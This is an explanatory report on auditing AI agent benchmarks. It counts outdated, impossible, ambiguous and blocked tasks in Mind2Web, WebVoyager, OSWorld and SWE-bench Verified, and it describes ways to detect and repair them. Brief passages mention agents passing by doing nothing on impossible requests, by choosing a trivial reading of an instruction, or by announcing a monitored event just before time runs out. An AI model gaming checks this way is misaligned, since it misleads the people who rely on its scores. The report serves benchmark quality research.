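# Validity audits of agent benchmarks: how many older tasks are outdated, ambiguous or impossible to carry out

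## What an agent benchmark task consists of and how old tasks are reused

An AI agent is a program, now built around a large language model, that carries out instructions by clicking, typing and running commands in software. An agent benchmark is a set of such instructions, with an environment to carry them out in and a way to decide whether the agent succeeded. An agent's score is usually the share of tasks it completes. Good tasks take time and money to write, so researchers who build a new benchmark often start from the tasks of an older one. These reused tasks are called seed tasks.

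Some seed tasks have become defective since they were written, because the date in the instruction has passed, the shop has dropped a feature, or the website now blocks automated browsers. A validity audit is a systematic check of how many tasks in a benchmark are fit to measure what its makers intended, and the audit rate is the share of examined tasks that the auditors find defective. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a widely used collection of web tasks from 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. The meaning of such a figure depends on which part of the task has failed.

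### The parts of a task

The instruction in one Mind2Web task is to compare the fare types for a one-adult ticket from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin, Texas, on April 29th 2023. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) used this task as a demonstration when they tested GPT-4 in *Mind2Web*. The environment is the website on which the agent acts, here an airline's booking site (apparently United's, since it links to United's TikTok account). The starting state is the site's condition when the attempt begins, here the homepage with every form field reset to its default value. The reference path, also called the ground-truth trajectory, is the sequence of steps a human annotator took to complete the task. Here it begins with typing Springfield into the departure field, clicking the airport that the site suggests, and doing the same for Austin.

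The last part of a task is the checker, the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. Mind2Web's checker is a program that scores each step separately. At each step, the agent receives the instruction, the current page and the correct earlier actions, and has to predict which element of the page to use next and whether to click it, type into it or select an option from it. A step counts only if both the element and the operation match the recording, and a task counts only if every step does. Under this strict rule, the largest model that Deng and colleagues trained got 52.0% of steps right on test tasks from websites that its training data covered, but only 5.2% of whole tasks.

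The checker accepts equivalent elements on the same page, such as a button and the text inside it, but it doesn't accept a different route. An agent fails as soon as it takes a sensible action that nobody recorded, and Deng and colleagues acknowledged that this produces false negatives. Mind2Web's checker is therefore little more than the reference path. According to the dataset card from the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University laboratory behind Mind2Web, each record holds the instruction, the name of the website, the HTML of the page before each action, the operation, and the acceptable elements. It has no field for an expected answer or end state, or for the date on which the annotator visited the page. Anyone who wants to run the task on a newer version of the website has to supply a new checker.

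### The original Mind2Web

For Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues chose 137 websites in 31 domains, mostly by popularity in the United States, and hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to propose tasks and then demonstrate them. To give the workers ideas, the team showed them sample tasks from ChatGPT. (The paper calls these samples "seed tasks", a different use of the term.) The team prompted ChatGPT to include mock-up details such as names, identifiers and dates, to make the tasks more specific and realistic, and all five samples printed in the paper contain a date. Workers were told not to copy the samples, but the specific details that made Mind2Web tasks realistic also made some of them liable to go out of date.

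The workers demonstrated their tasks with a purpose-built tool. They selected an element on the page, then chose an operation, which the tool carried out. For steps with real effects, such as posting a comment or scheduling an appointment, they used a special click that the tool recorded but did not execute. Before recording, workers practised on the site, closed its pop-ups and cleared any CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) so that neither would appear in the demonstration. The team had also picked only websites that its tool could access without problems. The recordings therefore leave out obstacles that an agent may face when it attempts the tasks later.

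Deng and colleagues then verified all 2,411 demonstrations by hand. They discarded 61 and kept 2,350, with an average of 7.3 actions each. In 390 of the retained tasks, about one in six, they reworded the instruction to fit the recorded actions better, and in 187 they removed superfluous steps. These checks made the instructions and reference paths agree as of early 2023, but could not show how long they would continue to match the website.

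### Snapshot, live and self-hosted environments

Mind2Web is a snapshot benchmark, whose tasks run on saved copies of web pages. One car-rental page in the dataset will always have 19 March 2023 selected as the pick-up date. On the saved pages, April 29th 2023 is still in the future and the flight to Austin is still on sale, so the instruction, starting state, reference path and checker remain consistent with the pages. However, the saved pages become less like the live web over time.

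A small experiment suggests that scores depend on whether agents are tested on saved pages or live websites. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) ran the same 40 tasks on both. On the saved pages, MindAct, the system that Deng and colleagues had trained on Mind2Web, got 44.3% of steps right, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites, MindAct reached 25.5% of the checkpoints and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. The size of this reversal is uncertain, because steps and checkpoints are different measures and MindAct completed three whole tasks on the live sites to GPT-4's four. But a ranking from saved pages may not hold on the live web.

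In a live benchmark the tasks run on real websites as they are on the day of the test, so every part of a task can become outdated. Dates in the instruction pass. Sites remove pages and features from the environment and add pop-ups or bot checks to the starting state. Redesigns break the reference path. If the checker relies on a stored answer, that can become outdated too. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this in the answers to its own live benchmark. It labels only 22.3% of them "golden", meaning that the possible responses could be listed and were expected to be stable in the short term. The rest are labelled "possible", some because the task is open-ended or has too many correct answers to list, others because the information changes, like the price of a flight.

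A self-hosted benchmark avoids most of this because its websites or programs run on the evaluator's own machines and change only when the evaluator changes them. WebArena, a small set of working websites that evaluators can install, is a common example. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that benchmark makers freeze the environment at release and avoid external websites that keep changing.

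In practice, benchmarks still end up with live parts. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 computer-use tasks, many of which need only local applications. For *cua-speedrun* (2026), three reviewers checked all of them and kept the 295 that they unanimously judged not to require a live public service. The other 74, a fifth of this nominally self-contained benchmark, depend or may depend on the outside web. Replica websites on someone else's server can also be unreachable. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) lost three older tasks because its network could not reach the replica's host.

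### The line of descent from Mind2Web

Researchers have reused Mind2Web's tasks in all three kinds of environment. WebVoyager, by He and colleagues, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. The team rewrote some Mind2Web tasks for five websites, including Google Flights and Booking, and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo as examples from which to write more. They checked the new tasks, rewrote them where necessary and added them to the examples. Many WebVoyager tasks therefore derive from Mind2Web only in that a language model imitated its tasks.

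Pan and colleagues reused tasks more directly. Their Mind2Web-Live has 542 tasks from Mind2Web, which annotators worked through again on the live sites. It replaces the step-by-step checker with "key nodes", which are states that every successful attempt must pass through. For a task about top-rated upcoming adventure films, one key node is applying the adventure filter. Pan and colleagues identified key nodes by page address where they could, because a redesign tends to break references to individual page elements.

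Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They kept 167 tasks from Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 themselves. Three quarters of the tasks therefore originated with crowd workers in 2023.

The newest benchmark in this chain of reuse, *WebHarbor* (2026), is self-hosted. It found about 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated and 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks blocked, so coding agents and human reviewers rebuilt the two benchmarks' websites as 153 local ones. WebHarbor started from WebVoyager's 643 tasks but left out those of Online-Mind2Web, most of which only ask for information and so exercise few functions behind a login. Mind2Web's own tasks are also still used directly. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) gives them to a coding agent as specifications, and the agent generates websites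 to fit them.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues name two conditions that a benchmark must meet before its scores can be trusted as measures of ability. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity holds when the evaluation result is positive if and only if the agent did the task. Together they form a chain:

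capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive result

A task can lack task validity or outcome validity without lacking both. If the Austin flight task is moved from its saved page to the airline's live site, it loses task validity because no agent can get fares for a day in April 2023. It keeps outcome validity because a checker that marks every attempt as a failure is right every time. The opposite can happen in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software problems reported on the website GitHub. Even when a competent agent could fix the problem, the tests used to check repairs can miss edge cases and pass a wrong one.

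The phrase "if and only if" also covers tasks that are too easy. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that wrote one Google query and opened a returned link to look for the answer. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. A checker should accept these successes as real, but they required almost none of the website navigation that the benchmark is meant to test. An audit that looks only for tasks that can no longer be completed will not identify tasks that are too easy.

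The two conditions are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. τ-bench, which tests agents in customer service, deliberately includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. It counts an attempt at these as successful if the database stays unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity in one place and attribute it to the outcome checks in another. Both readings are defensible, depending on whether the task is to leave the booking alone or to recognise that the rules forbid the change. An impossible request is not a defect if the benchmark's makers intended it and the checker rewards the right response.

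### Four defects

Audits of older web tasks look mostly for four defects. An outdated task was sound when it was written but no longer is. An unexecutable task is one that no competent person or agent could complete in the current environment. An ambiguous task has an instruction with several reasonable readings that a checker would score differently. A blocked task fails because the website refuses or challenges automated browsers. An invalid task is one that fails an audit for any of these reasons or another, although Xue and colleagues use "invalid" only for tasks that no longer work.

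The categories overlap only partly. When a site moves a menu, the reference path becomes outdated, but the agent may still reach the goal by another route. Whether a site blocks an agent depends partly on the network the agent connects from. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 20 Online-Mind2Web tasks because nine websites restricted access from the network it used, but a laboratory on another network might be able to reach those sites.

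One task can have several defects. The flight to Austin is outdated and, on the live site, unexecutable. It would also be blocked if the airline challenged automated browsers. It is arguably ambiguous, because "compare the fare types" leaves unclear whether the agent should stop at a page of fares or report the differences. Deng and colleagues had conventions for such cases, such as ending the recording at the search results when the task was to find an item. But these conventions are visible only in the reference path, so they are lost when somebody reuses the instruction alone. Because defects overlap, auditors who record only one reason per task will undercount some defects, while those who record every reason will get rates that add up to more than the share of invalid tasks.

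## Checking whether a task can still be carried out

Nobody can now compare fares for a flight to Austin on April 29th 2023, but most old tasks are harder to judge. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from its audit of WebVoyager, in which two annotators examined all 643 tasks by hand. The sports site ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its homepage depending on the visitor's location, so the same task can be simple in one country and much harder in another. A claim that a task still works is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom, from where, on what date and with what account.

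### When a task is executable

A task is executable under given conditions if at least one sequence of permitted actions leads from its starting state to a state that fulfils the instruction. The conditions are the actor (a competent person, or an agent confined to a browser), the network location, the date and time, the account, and any limits on time or computing resources. Any of these can determine whether a task is executable. For example, some websites can't be used without a login. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that some memory and disk space limits in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, were so tight that correct solutions could fail.

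This definition mentions neither the reference path nor the checker, so it separates four cases that all look like a failed task.

A task can become impossible when a website it depends on changes. One OSWorld task relied on speedtest.net letting visitors export their results as a CSV file. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a report on repairs to the benchmark, the site has since removed this feature.

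The goal may be possible although the reference path is dead, as when a site moves a menu.

An agent can do a task correctly and still fail if the checker depends on something that has since moved or changed. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a web agent on 100 public tasks on live sites and found 13 whose stored answers no longer matched the site or relied on a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100.

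A task can also fail because its site is temporarily down. Akkil and colleagues allow evaluators to repeat an attempt after a temporary outage, but not after an agent's own error. Auditors need a similar rule, because a task that fails during an outage can be carried out once the site is back. WebFovea could not reach the sites for 16 of its tasks from the network it used. Auditors would have to retry those tasks at other times and from other networks to find out which can no longer be carried out.

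One success proves that a task can be carried out under the conditions of that attempt. Failures are much weaker evidence, since an untried route might work. Evaluators have nevertheless been quick to call tasks impossible. Browser Use, the maker of an open-source web agent, removed 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, while two other developers, Skyvern and Convergence, removed only eight and three. Akkil and colleagues judged many of the 55 to be merely difficult. *RMSWeb* (2026) later based its own selection on Browser Use's and described the 55 as outdated tasks that could not be fixed by changing dates. If Akkil and colleagues are correct, that description cannot be true of all 55.

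Reviewers can easily mistake a hard task for an impossible one. One WebVoyager task is to find a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, which often requires going through several pages of search results. A reviewer who gave up after the first page might have deleted the task. Skyvern changed the requirement to at least 4.5 stars.

### Attempting the task by hand

The most direct check is to have a reviewer attempt the task. The reviewer starts from the specified page, follows the instruction without looking at the reference path, and notes the outcome, date and location. If the attempt fails, the reviewer looks for another route and tries again on another day.

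Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, required a live attempt at each task before admitting it to their benchmark. Each task spans several websites. They started with 139 popular sites and dropped those that required a login or blocked automated access, which left 108. A browser agent catalogued the functions of each site, and a language model combined these functions into 600 task proposals. Eight annotators kept the 512 proposals that met a real need and required the agent to discover the information it carried from one site to the next. A model then turned these into concrete tasks.

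Twelve annotators, all computer science graduate students, removed redundant tasks and reviewed the others for rationality, complexity, executability, evaluability and topic safety. They also carried out each task on the live websites, and the team then tested the tasks with agents. Of the original 512 tasks, 420 remain in the final benchmark. The 92 removed tasks include redundant ones and ones that failed other criteria, so they can't be used to calculate the share of tasks that were impossible to carry out.

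The live attempt catches mistakes from the automated stages. When Xu and colleagues checked 36 of the 108 site catalogues, they found 92.3% of the entries correct. Most of the errors were controls, such as particular drop-down menus, that the cataloguing agent had expected but the site did not have. A task that depends on a missing control fails as soon as an annotator tries it.

However, the same twelve annotators later served as the human baseline, with an hour for each task, and fully completed only 10% of the tasks they attempted. Xu and colleagues explain that people could perform the individual steps but usually missed one requirement in a long task. This is plausible for tasks that average seven complex actions and four acts of visual interpretation, but it suggests that the annotators' attempts before a task was admitted had to meet a looser standard than the checker's. Those earlier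 attempts are good evidence that the steps work on the live sites, but weaker evidence that a complete answer would pass. Running the checker on each annotator's own attempt before admitting the task would close this gap.

Manual attempts have other limitations. A website may block agents but not people. A reviewer who finds a new route will not notice that the reference path no longer works, which matters if the checker depends on that path. The result also goes out of date, so Xu and colleagues kept annotation and evaluation of each task within about a week of each other.

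### Replaying the recorded steps

Repeating every attempt by hand every few months takes a lot of work, so Pan and colleagues automated part of it for Mind2Web-Live. When an annotator first works through a task, a browser plug-in records each action, the path to the page element, the value entered and the element's position on the screen. A replay tool runs on a schedule, looks for the matching elements on the current page and repeats the steps. If a step fails, or if one of the checker's conditions no longer works, the tool raises an alert with an error message. A person then inspects the task and deletes it or records it again.

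Over three months, Pan and colleagues found problems in 18 of the 542 tasks (3.3%). Seven tasks had expired. In the other 11, the recorded path had changed, so the team annotated it again. Deleting every task whose recording no longer worked would have removed more usable tasks than expired ones. The repairs took about half as much human work per task as the original annotation.

Replay can also miss defects. If a site keeps its search box and buttons but changes the information behind them, every click still succeeds, and the tool raises no alert unless the checker covers the changed information. The tool can also miss a change if it matches an old button to a similar-looking one that does something else.

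The maintainers of KNOWS, a benchmark of research tasks, trust automation less. Their paper, *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), lists 23 web addresses and 20 tasks with answers taken from websites, all of which the benchmark's checkers rely on. The maintainers commit to checking these by hand at regular intervals. They plan to run automatic checks alongside and to switch only when these have proved consistently accurate. Checking by hand takes more work at first, but it will show how many defects the automatic checks miss, which Pan and colleagues do not report for their replay tool.

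### Running a known solution through the checker

Maintainers of a self-hosted benchmark can test a task's environment and checker together. They build the environment from scratch, run a solution they know is correct, and grade the result with the checker. If the solution fails, something has broken in the environment, the solution or the checker.

Buchanan and colleagues used this test in their audit of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had been extensively reviewed before release. They repaired 28 tasks, 12 of which had become outdated because the software packages, public services or web content they depended on had changed. Each of these changes broke the task's known solution, so rerunning the solutions detected them all. The maintainers detected them less reliably when they had language models read the task files.

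The test shows little about how a checker handles other solutions, because a checker written around the known solution will normally accept it even if it wrongly rejects valid alternatives. Sixteen of the 28 repaired tasks had a mismatch between the instruction and the checker (some had other defects as well), and the checker often rejected valid solutions from agents. On a task about a program that is valid in both C and Python, agents passed 5% of the time before the checker was relaxed and 80% afterwards.

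This method is harder to use on live websites, where the correct answer may change. WebFovea suggests storing a dated screenshot with every reference answer. A reviewer could then tell whether the site has changed or the answer was wrong from the start.

### Inspecting tasks that every agent fails

It takes less work to find suspicious tasks by running several agents and listing the tasks that none of them solves. A reviewer then reads the records of these attempts to decide whether the site, the checker or the agents were at fault. In *FocusMem* (2026), a language model does this first sorting. It checks the complete record of an attempt for obstacles that the site imposed, including pages that fail to load, login walls, regional blocks, and adverts that redirect the browser to another site.

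WebFovea's agent answered about 55 of the 100 tasks correctly in at least one run. Outdated or differently defined answers and unreachable sites account for up to 29 of the rest, although these categories are approximate and overlap. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, three of the 28 defective tasks had a pass rate of zero before repair. Agents solved all three at least occasionally afterwards, and the pass rate for one, which involves segmenting images of cells, rose to 53.3%.

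But three other defective tasks in Terminal-Bench had pass rates of 5% before repair and at least 66.7% after. Because a few attempts had succeeded, a search for tasks that every agent fails would have missed them. Such a search would also miss broken tasks that are too easy to pass. In a task about fixing the layout of a document, a faulty environment left the checker with nothing to compare the result against, so the checker accepted wrong answers. The task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after repair.

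This method is more useful when the agents are better. On CAP, the best agent fully completed 8% of tasks, so a list of the tasks that every agent failed would include most of the benchmark and barely help a reviewer find the defective ones. As agents improve, the few tasks they all still fail are more likely to be defective.

### Fixed dates

A task with a fixed date expires at a predictable time, while a website redesign may break a task without warning. WebVoyager has more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, about 12% of the total. Evaluators usually repair these tasks by moving the dates into the future, but there is no standard for how far. Akkil and colleagues report that the developers of the agent Agent-E added eight months, and that many others do not explain what they did.

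The size of the date shift affects a task's difficulty because agents often have to click through a calendar month by month. One WebVoyager task asks for a hotel in Bali from January 1 to January 4, 2024. Suppose the calendar opens on the current month and shows one month at a time. If an evaluator adds eight months to the dates, the stay begins on September 1, 2024, and an agent tested in July 2024 has to click forward twice. If another evaluator adds three years, the stay begins on January 1, 2027, and an agent needs three clicks if tested in October 2026 but ten if tested in March 2026. Each click is another chance for error, so the same instructions can be harder for one agent than for another, depending on when each is tested.

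Akkil and colleagues solve this with a template whose dates a script computes when the evaluation is run. For the Bali task, it uses two formulas:

arrival = today + 20 days

departure = today + 24 days

In the example, the script produces a stay from May 20 to May 24, 2025, so "today" was April 30. Since the arrival date is always 20 days away, the agent never has to click forward more than once on the calendar described above.

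The template keeps the lead time constant but lets the season vary. The original stay was three nights over New Year, while the new one is four nights at whatever time of year the evaluation takes place, with different prices and availability. Moving dates by whole years keeps the season constant but lets the lead time vary. Only evaluators who test at the same time each year can hold both constant. Evaluators also have to run the script shortly before the attempt, because some of the generated dates will have passed within three weeks.

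Updating a task's dates also requires checking the days of the week. Another WebVoyager task asks for a hotel near the Louvre for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", but March 3 was a Sunday that year. In 2023, the same dates ran from Friday to Sunday, so perhaps somebody had already updated the year without checking the weekdays. Adding three years to the 2024 dates would make the weekend run from Wednesday to Friday. A template for this task has to find a suitable Friday as well as count days.

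A date in the checker needs the same treatment as a date in the instruction. XLANG Lab improved the way OSWorld's checkers calculate relative dates. The lab also extended some booking periods from four months to eight or more, so that agents would find something available.

Another option is to write the instruction without a date. Xu and colleagues told the model that wrote CAP's tasks to prefer "next weekend" to June 20, 2026, and to add a fallback, such as trying the following weekend if nothing is on. These instructions need no script, but the agent has to work out the date, and how much it has to search depends on what is on that week. The answer can also depend on when the task is run, as with a WebVoyager task that asks for locksmiths that are "open now". Akkil and colleagues changed it to ask for locksmiths open at 10 a.m. Pan and colleagues avoided all these problems by leaving out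 tasks that mention specific dates or times, but this excluded many ordinary booking tasks.

### Tasks that are infeasible on purpose

Some OSWorld tasks are intentionally infeasible, and the right response is to say so. These tasks, like the impossible requests in τ-bench, are not defects in themselves, but an auditor should still check that they are actually impossible, because the benchmark can be wrong about this.

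One OSWorld task asks the agent to customise the background of VS Code, a code editor. XLANG Lab, which made the benchmark, marked the task infeasible because the editor's built-in options were not sufficient. Agents did it by installing an extension, which the lab had not thought of. The lab found the same mistake in tasks it had considered impossible within one application, which agents completed by using several.

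The VS Code task can be carried out if agents may install extensions, which would make its label wrong, but the label is right if the instruction limits them to built-in features. XLANG Lab added such restrictions to some instructions during its repairs. They have to be explicit because an agent can easily download an image, but not from within the image editor GIMP, and some tasks did not make clear whether the agent had to use GIMP.

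When a request may already have been met, someone has to decide what the instruction means before applying the definition of executability. For example, OSWorld asks an agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is unavailable. If "unavailable" counts as "off", the task is executable without any actions, and the agent should report success. If the agent has to operate the switch, the task is infeasible.

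Tasks designed to be infeasible can become outdated if a new feature or extension makes them possible. The usual checks are little help because there is no reference path to replay and a person is expected to fail the task. A reviewer should instead look for attempts in which an agent fulfilled the request but the checker marked it as a failure, since one such attempt is enough to show that the "infeasible" label is wrong.

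*SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor a website until something happens, includes 20 tasks in which the event never occurs. An agent succeeds at these only if it is still watching when the simulation ends. They are meant to discourage agents from always announcing the event just before time runs out. The tasks can be carried out, since the agent only has to keep waiting, but an auditor who looked for a recorded moment of completion would find none and might wrongly discard them.

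### APIs that disappear

Tasks that don't use web pages can also expire. ToolBench (2023) gave agents access to thousands of real APIs, which let one program request data or services from another. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated some of ToolBench's experiments months later and got notably lower scores for every method they tried. When they had a language model write a test call for each API, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the benchmark's access key no longer gave permission.

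ToolBench's scoring rule made the problem harder to see. A language model first judged whether each task was solvable, and the agent passed any task judged unsolvable, whatever it answered. In one run on 200 tasks, the model judged 68 unsolvable and found only 17 answers that solved their task, yet the agent's pass rate was 50.5%, or 101 tasks. About two thirds of the passes came from tasks the model had judged unsolvable. These judgements also varied between runs. When an agent used a different search method on the same 200 tasks, the model judged only 23 of them unsolvable.

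Guo and colleagues replaced this rule with a fixed set of tasks. They asked three language models to judge all 1,100 test tasks and kept the 765 that passed. The models judged the tasks without carrying them out, so the 335 rejections don't measure how many tasks dead APIs had made impossible.

To keep the remaining tasks working, Guo and colleagues built a virtual server between the agents and the APIs. It first checks for a saved response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, a language model imitates the API using its documentation and up to five real examples. The server saves the new response for reuse. The agent always gets an answer, but answers generated by the language model may be false. This is acceptable for testing whether the agent can choose and combine tools, but less so for testing whether it can find a fact.

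*Notation Matters* (2026) still relied on this approach when it compared data formats for agents, using 330 tasks from StableToolBench that the virtual server can answer. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) instead built its tasks on tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. It presents the protocol as a stable alternative to individual APIs. A common standard spares agents from changes in the format of each call, but a tool that depends on an outside service will still fail when that service closes.

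## Checking whether an instruction has one clear meaning

In one OSWorld task, the agent was instructed to fill all blank cells in a spreadsheet. XLANG Lab later noticed that this could mean every empty cell in the sheet or only those in a certain range. An agent can do either, so testing whether the task can be carried out would not reveal the ambiguity. It becomes a problem when the checker accepts only one of the two results.

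### What makes a task ambiguous

A task is ambiguous if its instruction has at least two reasonable readings and the checker passes an agent that correctly follows one but fails an agent that correctly follows another. A reading is reasonable if a competent, careful person with the same information as the agent could settle on it. The same instruction can be ambiguous in one benchmark but not in another, because their checkers may accept different readings.

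A vague instruction is harmless if an agent can pass by following any reasonable interpretation of it. In another OSWorld task, the agent must join two CSV files (plain-text tables), but the instruction doesn't specify what to do with their header rows. XLANG Lab decided to give full marks for any valid way of joining the files, so the task is no longer ambiguous even though the instruction is still vague.

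A stricter checker can make a task ambiguous. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for requirements that the tests of coding benchmarks fail to check. One task asks for a feature that writes output to a file, which the user names after a colon. The instruction doesn't mention file paths that contain a colon. The reference solution handles them and many agents' solutions don't, but the official tests don't include one, so both pass. Adding a test for such paths would make the task ambiguous, so Yao and colleagues report this as a defect in the instruction and don't count it as a failure by the agents.

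Ambiguity is also different from difficulty. WebVoyager's five-star cookie recipe is hard to find, but everyone knows what to look for.

Finally, a clear instruction can have a checker that is too narrow. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the agent has to mark an old function as deprecated, so that it still works but warns programmers to use a newer one. The test requires an exact wording for the warning, which the instruction doesn't give. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses this task to show how a valid solution can fail. The goal has only one reading, so the fix is to relax the test or state the wording in the instruction.

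It is sometimes hard to tell whether two agents read an instruction differently or carried out the same reading in different ways. One OSWorld task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The spacing of the empty line between them may or may not change, depending on how the agent selects the text. XLANG Lab treated this as a fault in the checker, which was too narrow, but the instruction could also be called ambiguous about the empty line. Either way, the checker should accept both results.

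XLANG Lab preferred to change the checker rather than the instruction, because this kept old and new scores more comparable. It reworded instructions only when it had to, for example by specifying a file format or an exact range. Having the checker accept every reading works when the readings are few and about equally demanding. If one reading makes the task trivial, rewording the instruction is better, because otherwise agents can pass by choosing that reading.

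### The screening behind SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed protocol for finding unclear instructions comes from software repair. In SWE-bench, an agent receives a problem report from GitHub and the project's code. Tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, and that the agent never sees, then determine whether its solution passes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen problems, with three developers labelling each problem separately. The developers first had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

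OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told the developers to imagine having to solve the problem from the report and the code alone, with no chance to ask for clarification. They were told not to follow links or read the discussion below the report. After rating the description, they studied the original fix and its tests, then rated whether the tests would accept all reasonable solutions. They had to justify each rating in at least 100 characters.

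| Severity | Problem description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | Has gaps, but a sensible reading exists | Accept most correct solutions, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, and unclear what would count as success | May reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else |

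OpenAI treated severities 0 and 1 as minor and discarded tasks rated 2 or 3. A description could therefore have gaps if an experienced engineer could fill them sensibly.

The developers rated difficulty separately by estimating how long a fix would take. If a report was too vague to solve, they were to assume that somebody had clarified what the solution should achieve, but not how to achieve it. This prevented a vague request for a five-minute change from counting as a hard problem.

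Developers were told to familiarise themselves with the original fix before they rated the description. This order may have made descriptions look clearer than they were, because someone who already knows the fix can easily overlook what the description leaves out.

One of OpenAI's examples has defects in both its description and its tests. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent could conclude that the setting should work and repair it, or that the library ignores it on purpose. The scikit-learn developers deprecated the setting, and the test requires a warning with the exact wording they settled on in a discussion the agent can't see. The annotation instructions give this problem as an example of severity 2 for the description and 3 for the tests.

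OpenAI reports that 38.3% of the problems were flagged for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. It removed 68.3% for these or other major issues, so at least 31.1% of all problems had both flags (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3 = 31.1). This overlap matters because a task is ambiguous in the sense used here only if its description allows several readings and its tests reject one of them. Another 23% to 30% of problems were flagged for their tests but not their descriptions, which suggests that those tests were too narrow.

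About 539 problems passed the screening. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take more than an hour to solve, then drew the rest at random to reach the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Some of these may still be ambiguous. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how that research group runs the benchmark, mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contain errors.

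### Why the harshest label also removes sound tasks

OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels, so a single developer could remove a problem that the other two considered sound. It chose this rule because annotators easily miss defects, and acknowledged that the rule would also remove more good problems.

Removing every problem that at least one developer flags can discard many sound problems. Suppose, hypothetically, that three developers each wrongly flag 10% of sound problems and that their mistakes are independent. This rule would then remove 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the sound problems.

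| Flags needed to remove a problem | Sound problems removed | Defective problems removed |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 97.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 78.4% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 34.3% |

Asking separate questions about the description and the tests creates six chances for a mistaken flag. At the same error rate, 1 − 0.9⁶ = 46.9% of sound problems would be removed. A benchmark maker who has plenty of problems and wants the remaining ones to be good can reasonably accept this loss, but the share removed is then a poor estimate of the share that was defective.

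The real labels give very different rates under different rules. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reused OpenAI's annotations but kept only the problems on which all three developers agreed. All three flagged an unclear description in 61 of the 1,699 problems (3.6%), while at least one developer flagged it in 38.3%. For unfair tests, the share falls from 61.1% to 18.9% when all three must agree. The true rates probably lie between these figures, because requiring three flags misses many real defects.

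A problem can be flawed even when all the developers labeling it approve it. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* removed 148 problems from its data on tests after two of its researchers reviewed the unanimous labels. They looked for tests that all three developers had approved but that required an exact error message missing from the description. They also dropped any problem they could not agree on.

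The screening also changed the mix of problems. OpenAI estimated that 77.8% of the original problems would take less than an hour, so about 377 of the 1,699 would take longer. Only 45 of these are in SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI kept as many as possible. About 12% of the long problems were kept, compared with 37% of the short ones. The figures can't show whether long problems are defective more often or just give three reviewers more to object to.

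Annotators can also combine their labels through discussion. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends SWE-bench to other programming languages, two annotators labelled each of 2,456 problems, then reviewed each other's work until they agreed on one label. The team kept 1,632 problems. Discussion can correct a simple oversight, which the harshest-label rule can't, but it can also let the more confident annotator decide the label.

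The rule for combining annotators' judgements matters less when they rarely disagree. In *VABench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial skills for agents that act in a physical or simulated space, three annotators judged recorded attempts against nine criteria and were unanimous 95.69% of the time. Switching between three such rules changed the average result for any test condition by at most 6.25 percentage points. OpenAI's developers were unanimous on only 65% of descriptions and 58% of tests, including the problems that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* later removed.

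### Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. This can be high by chance if one label is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard correction, compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that random labelling at the same overall rates would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

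Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) calculated alpha for OpenAI's labels after reducing each label to acceptable or unacceptable. They report 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the descriptions, although another passage gives the second figure as 0.21. They treat values below about 0.66 as poor.

The counts of unanimous problems imply that any two developers who labelled the same description agreed about 77% of the time. Random labelling would have produced about 70% agreement, because most developers found most descriptions acceptable. For the tests, the developers agreed about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance. After accounting for chance, they therefore agreed more on the tests than on the descriptions, even though their raw agreement on the tests was lower.

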